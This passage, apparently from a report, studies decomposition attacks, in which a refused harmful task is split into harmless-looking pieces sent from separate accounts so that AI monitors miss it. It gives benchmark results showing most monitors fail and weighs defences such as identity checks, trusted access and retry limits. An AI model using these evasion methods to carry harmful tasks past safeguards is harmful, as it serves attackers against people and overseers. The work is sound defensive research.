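Sun and colleagues began with synthetic programming tasks in cybersecurity and ran them only in an isolated test environment. They set nine aside for development, and two commercial models refused to do any of the remaining 491 directly. Splitting the task into pieces worked for 262 of these, meaning that each answer passed its own tests and the combined result passed a final one. The benchmark consists of the 91 tasks for which they also obtained at least ten matched benign requests for every piece.

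The study compared ten policies: no defence, eight monitors that a service could build, and one privileged monitor that was always given the identity of the requested piece. A policy was acceptable only if it blocked at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The monitors' thresholds came from separate tasks, so some monitors exceeded these limits in the test. The main test used 21 of the 91 tasks, with 2,491 matched requests and one attempt per piece.

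| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched requests blocked | Unrelated requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model reading a summary of earlier requests | 97.64% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Classifier based on wording | 94.61% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Language model given descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.44% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Count of recognised pieces | 93.88% | 1.42% | 0% |
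| Guard model judging each request alone | 100% | 0% | 0.50% |
| TwinGate, the clustering monitor and a language model reading neutral records | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Privileged monitor counting pieces across all accounts | 0% | 22.34% | 0% |

The best monitor within the 1% limit therefore stopped fewer than one attack in forty. The three monitors that slightly exceeded the limit still missed about 94% of attacks, so a slightly looser limit would not have changed the conclusion.

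The privileged monitor, which interpreted every request perfectly, stopped every attack but also blocked many honest requests. When it counted pieces separately for each account, it blocked nobody, and every attack from new accounts succeeded. A hypothetical monitor that also had a record of who received each answer would stop every attack without blocking any honest request.

The thresholds transferred badly to 23 further tasks of kinds the monitors had not been tuned on. The monitor that read a summary stopped nearly all attacks but blocked 65% of matched requests. Choosing new thresholds using the test results helped only a little. At the 1% limit, the best monitor still let 96% of attacks through, and no monitor stopped every attack without blocking at least 65% of matched requests.

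### How realistic the assumptions are

The monitors in this experiment were weaker than those a large company could build. Four of them used a language model with only 2 billion parameters, which read at most 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched requests opened with more than 400 characters of background text, so the model usually didn't reach the question. These results are weak evidence of how well a strong model that reads whole requests would do. The mathematical limit doesn't depend on them, because it holds even for a monitor that understands every request perfectly.

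The assumption that attackers and honest users are indistinguishable matters more. The benchmark makes it true by design, so the experiment can't show how often it holds in practice. Many attackers in the published cases were easy to tell apart from ordinary users. Some first asked for the whole harmful task, others sent requests faster than a person could type, and one used the same fixed format on 29 accounts. A careful attacker could avoid all of these signs, but nobody knows how many attackers would.

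The honest requests were also artificial. Language models wrote them by placing each piece in an invented innocent setting, and 98% came from a single model. Real people with the same need might word their requests differently or ask for a slightly different piece.

The share of honest requests that must be blocked to stop a harmful task depends heavily on how many honest people want each piece. Every piece in the benchmark had between 10 and 53 matched requests, but real demand could vary much more. Suppose a task needs four pieces, three of which attract 1,000 honest requests each while the fourth attracts 10. Blocking every request for the fourth piece would stop the task and block only 10 of the 3,010 honest requests, or 0.33%. But attackers choose how to split a task, and would try to avoid a piece that almost nobody else wants.

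One experiment supports this point. With only one matched request for each attack request, the monitor that read a summary held attack success to 40% on the first attempt, but success rose to 84% when the attacker had five attempts. Tasks that share pieces also take fewer refusals to protect, because one refusal can stop several of them. Sun and colleagues calculate that if 80% of the pieces were shared, the cost of full protection would fall from 17.54% to 13.41%.

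A service may also care more about its overall false-alarm rate than about the rate among matched requests. In one of the simulated traffic mixes, matched requests made up 0.061% of ordinary traffic. The privileged monitor could then stop every first attempt while blocking only 0.0155% of all ordinary requests, or about 3,100 a day in the invented service. Sun and colleagues warn that this low overall rate makes the defence seem less disruptive than it is, since it still refuses about a quarter of the honest requests for these pieces. A service might reasonably accept those refusals to avoid helping with a biological weapon.

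The tasks are narrow. Each consists of small programs with automatic tests, so it is clear when a piece is complete. Pieces of a fraud or a biology project may overlap or take skill to combine, which could make the attacker's work harder to do and make it harder for a monitor to recognise when that work is complete.

### Why cross-account monitors still catch attacks

These results appear to contradict the original tests of the clustering monitor and TwinGate, in which each caught most of the attacks.

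The two earlier studies and the August experiment measured different abilities. In the earlier studies, the harmless traffic was mostly about other subjects, so a monitor could do well by recognising requests related to harmful tasks. In the August experiment, the difficult harmless requests were for exactly the same help the attacker sought. A monitor can refuse most such requests and still have a low false-alarm rate on general traffic, because they are rare there.

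The attacks in the clustering monitor's test also left more evidence linking their parts, because several agents worked on the same target. Brown and colleagues say that the monitor helps when an attack's parts leave enough repeated, related material to cluster, but doesn't solve distributed misuse.

In *TwinGate*, Sun and colleagues argued that an attacker can send only a limited number of useful requests for one harmful purpose before two of them are similar enough to trigger a block. In their simulations, adaptive attacks succeeded only 18% of the time. But honest users' requests for the same pieces would also resemble one another, so they would be blocked too.

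The August re-test used adapted versions of both designs, so it doesn't show that either is useless. The clustering monitor used the small language model instead of the original's GPT-4.1 mini. TwinGate read less than 5% of a typical request. After Sun and colleagues fixed TwinGate's problem, it distinguished pieces of harmful tasks from unrelated traffic moderately well, with an AUC of 0.78, but it still had no threshold that stopped attacks within the limits. Cross-account monitors are therefore most useful against attackers whose requests resemble one another and differ from those of honest users.

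### Checking who is asking

Sun and colleagues' limit applies only to monitors that use nothing but the service's ordinary records. Evidence from outside those records can distinguish the two cases. For example, if a service knew that all three accounts belonged to one person, it could combine their requests.

An identity check can provide this evidence because it is harder for an attacker to obtain several government documents than to open several accounts. The service could check only the people who ask for at least one of the pieces. In the three-piece example, this would spare about 970,000 ordinary users but still require checking about 30,000, or about 300 for each of the 100 campaigns.

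*Identity verification on Claude* says Anthropic is introducing identity checks for a few uses, including access to certain capabilities. Users present a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, keeps the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who people are and doesn't train its models on it. The document doesn't mention using the checks to link accounts that belong to the same person, though a monitor looking for split tasks would need those links.

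Some checks happen only after a service becomes suspicious of a user. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a policy taking effect in July 2026 could require a document scan, a selfie and a template of the user's face. A spokesperson said this applied to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. An account that sends one harmless-looking request is unlikely to be in that group.

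Identity checks also burden honest people. Users have criticised how long Persona keeps data, according to SC Media. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports complaints from Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, that Anthropic suspended their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

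Privacy-preserving credentials, which Sun and colleagues list among the possible remedies, could reduce some of these drawbacks. For example, a user might prove to a service that they hold only one account without revealing their name. Someone would still have to check each person before issuing a credential, which could exclude people without suitable documents.

### Trusted access

Knowing who a user is does not establish whether they have a legitimate reason for a request. Trusted-access programmes try to establish whether they do by checking the user's work or employer, then allow approved users to do more.

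Suppose 100 attackers and 100 honest professionals want the same complete set of pieces, and their requests are indistinguishable. Using only the requests, a service that stops 95 of the attackers must expect to stop 95 of the professionals as well. Now suppose it gives the complete set only to people who pass a check, which 80 of the professionals and five of the attackers can do. It still stops 95 attackers, but only 20 professionals lose access. (These pass rates are invented.)

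OpenAI combined several such measures when it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI initially let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work, and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also gives its monitors more context for accounts it considers high risk. This helps against someone who keeps using a suspicious account, but less against someone who spreads a few harmless-looking requests across new accounts.

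OpenAI expected the safeguards to disrupt users' work more at launch than it ultimately wants. It warned that they could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks that don't appear related to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the restrictions would keep some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. The delay can therefore inconvenience the person refused and leave other people exposed to attack.

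Trusted access also depends on approved people staying trustworthy, since a dishonest employee can pass the same check as an honest one.

### Payment and limits on retries

A service can also make new accounts expensive, but a flat fee isn't very effective against short campaigns. Each task in the August benchmark needs about four pieces, so an attacker using a separate account for each piece needs about four accounts. At $20 per account, 100 such campaigns would cost the attackers $8,000 in total, while the hypothetical service's million account holders would pay about $20 million. A fee high enough to deter a serious attacker would exclude many students and people in poorer countries.

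Payment details can be more useful evidence, because a shared card can link accounts. But people who share a family or company card would also appear linked, and requiring a card excludes people who don't have one.

Ordinary rate limits have little effect on a campaign of four requests from four accounts, because no account sends enough requests to reach a limit. Limits on retries are more promising, since retries remove much of the advantage that established accounts give a service. For example, the service could make a user wait a day after a refusal before asking for the same kind of help again, though this would also delay honest users it had refused by mistake.

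Such a limit works only if it applies to people rather than accounts, because otherwise an attacker can retry from a new account. The service needs an identity check or another reliable way to link accounts to people. It could reserve the waiting period for requests related to its most dangerous tasks, so most users would never encounter it.

### Keeping records for longer

Storing requests for longer doesn't overcome the two-worlds argument, since two identical logs remain identical however long they are. But old records become useful when the service later discovers that accounts are linked. If it learns in March that three accounts share a payment card, it can combine their requests from January only if it still has them.

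Keeping every request for a month poses a considerable privacy risk. The invented service would store about 600 million requests from a million accounts to look for 100 campaigns. Whoever holds those requests could misuse them, or hackers could steal them. People may also avoid asking about their health or legal problems if they know the service keeps a record.

The service could reduce this burden by keeping a narrower record. Some of the monitors that Sun and colleagues tested kept a list of the capabilities each request involved instead of its full text. If the service recorded only requests that matched a known piece of a dangerous task, and these made up 0.061% of its 20 million daily requests, it would keep about 12,200 entries a day. It would have to know the dangerous tasks and their pieces in advance, so it would miss unfamiliar ones. The list would also be sensitive, because it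 would show who had asked for help that could contribute to a weapon or a cyberattack.

### Controlling how people use the answers

The provider cannot see the attacker's final step because it happens outside the service. Sun and colleagues suggest restricting what people can do with the answers, for example by limiting an agent's tools, running its work in an isolated environment or authorising it for a single purpose.

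A longer history of requests would not show whether a company has agreed to let a security tester examine its network. The service could ask the tester for proof of that agreement, then let the agent work only on that network. An attacker without proof could still ask the same questions but couldn't use the agent against that network.

Providers are beginning to build products around this idea of scope. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a version of Astra that OpenAI built to keep vulnerability research "in scope". How well such restrictions stop split tasks will depend on how much of the work has to happen inside the provider's systems.

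The service has much less control when the model only gives information. Once someone has read an explanation or copied code, the service can't prevent them from combining it with something else. It could withhold the code and run it on the user's behalf, but honest programmers usually need the code itself. Companies with confidential data may also be unwilling to move it into the provider's environment.

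### Campaigns that no single company can observe

An attacker can also divide a task among AI companies, for example by sending each piece of the three-piece task to a different one. Suppose every campaign asks each company for the relevant piece, and 1% of ordinary accounts there ask for it too. Each company then has 4.6 nats of evidence, half of what it needs for even odds. The companies together would have 13.8 nats if they knew that the three accounts belonged to the same person.

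To establish that requests sent to different companies came from the same person, the companies would need a shared identifier, such as a payment card or a verified identity. They would also have to tell competitors something about their customers' requests, nearly all of which are innocent. Sharing only details of accounts they have already banned reveals information about fewer people. That can help a second company find an attacker whom the first has caught, but it doesn't help when each company has seen only one harmless-looking step.

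People already misuse several companies' models in combination, though not always through a decomposition attack. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an influence operation, probably Russian, had used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other models that generate video. OpenAI could examine the prompts, but any resulting videos would have been on another company's systems.

An attacker may do some of the work without sending requests to any company. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no provider keeps a log. In Brown and colleagues' test, an open-weight model directed the attacks, so the instructions that revealed the most about the attacker's intent never reached the monitored service.

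As open-weight models improve, attackers will need fewer pieces of a task from other sources. If an open-weight model can supply three pieces of a five-piece task, a monitored service receives two requests instead of five. In the invented service, this lowers the average evidence from flags from 0.42 to 0.17 nats. Once the model can supply four pieces, the attacker needs only one request, so the service can't combine evidence across requests.
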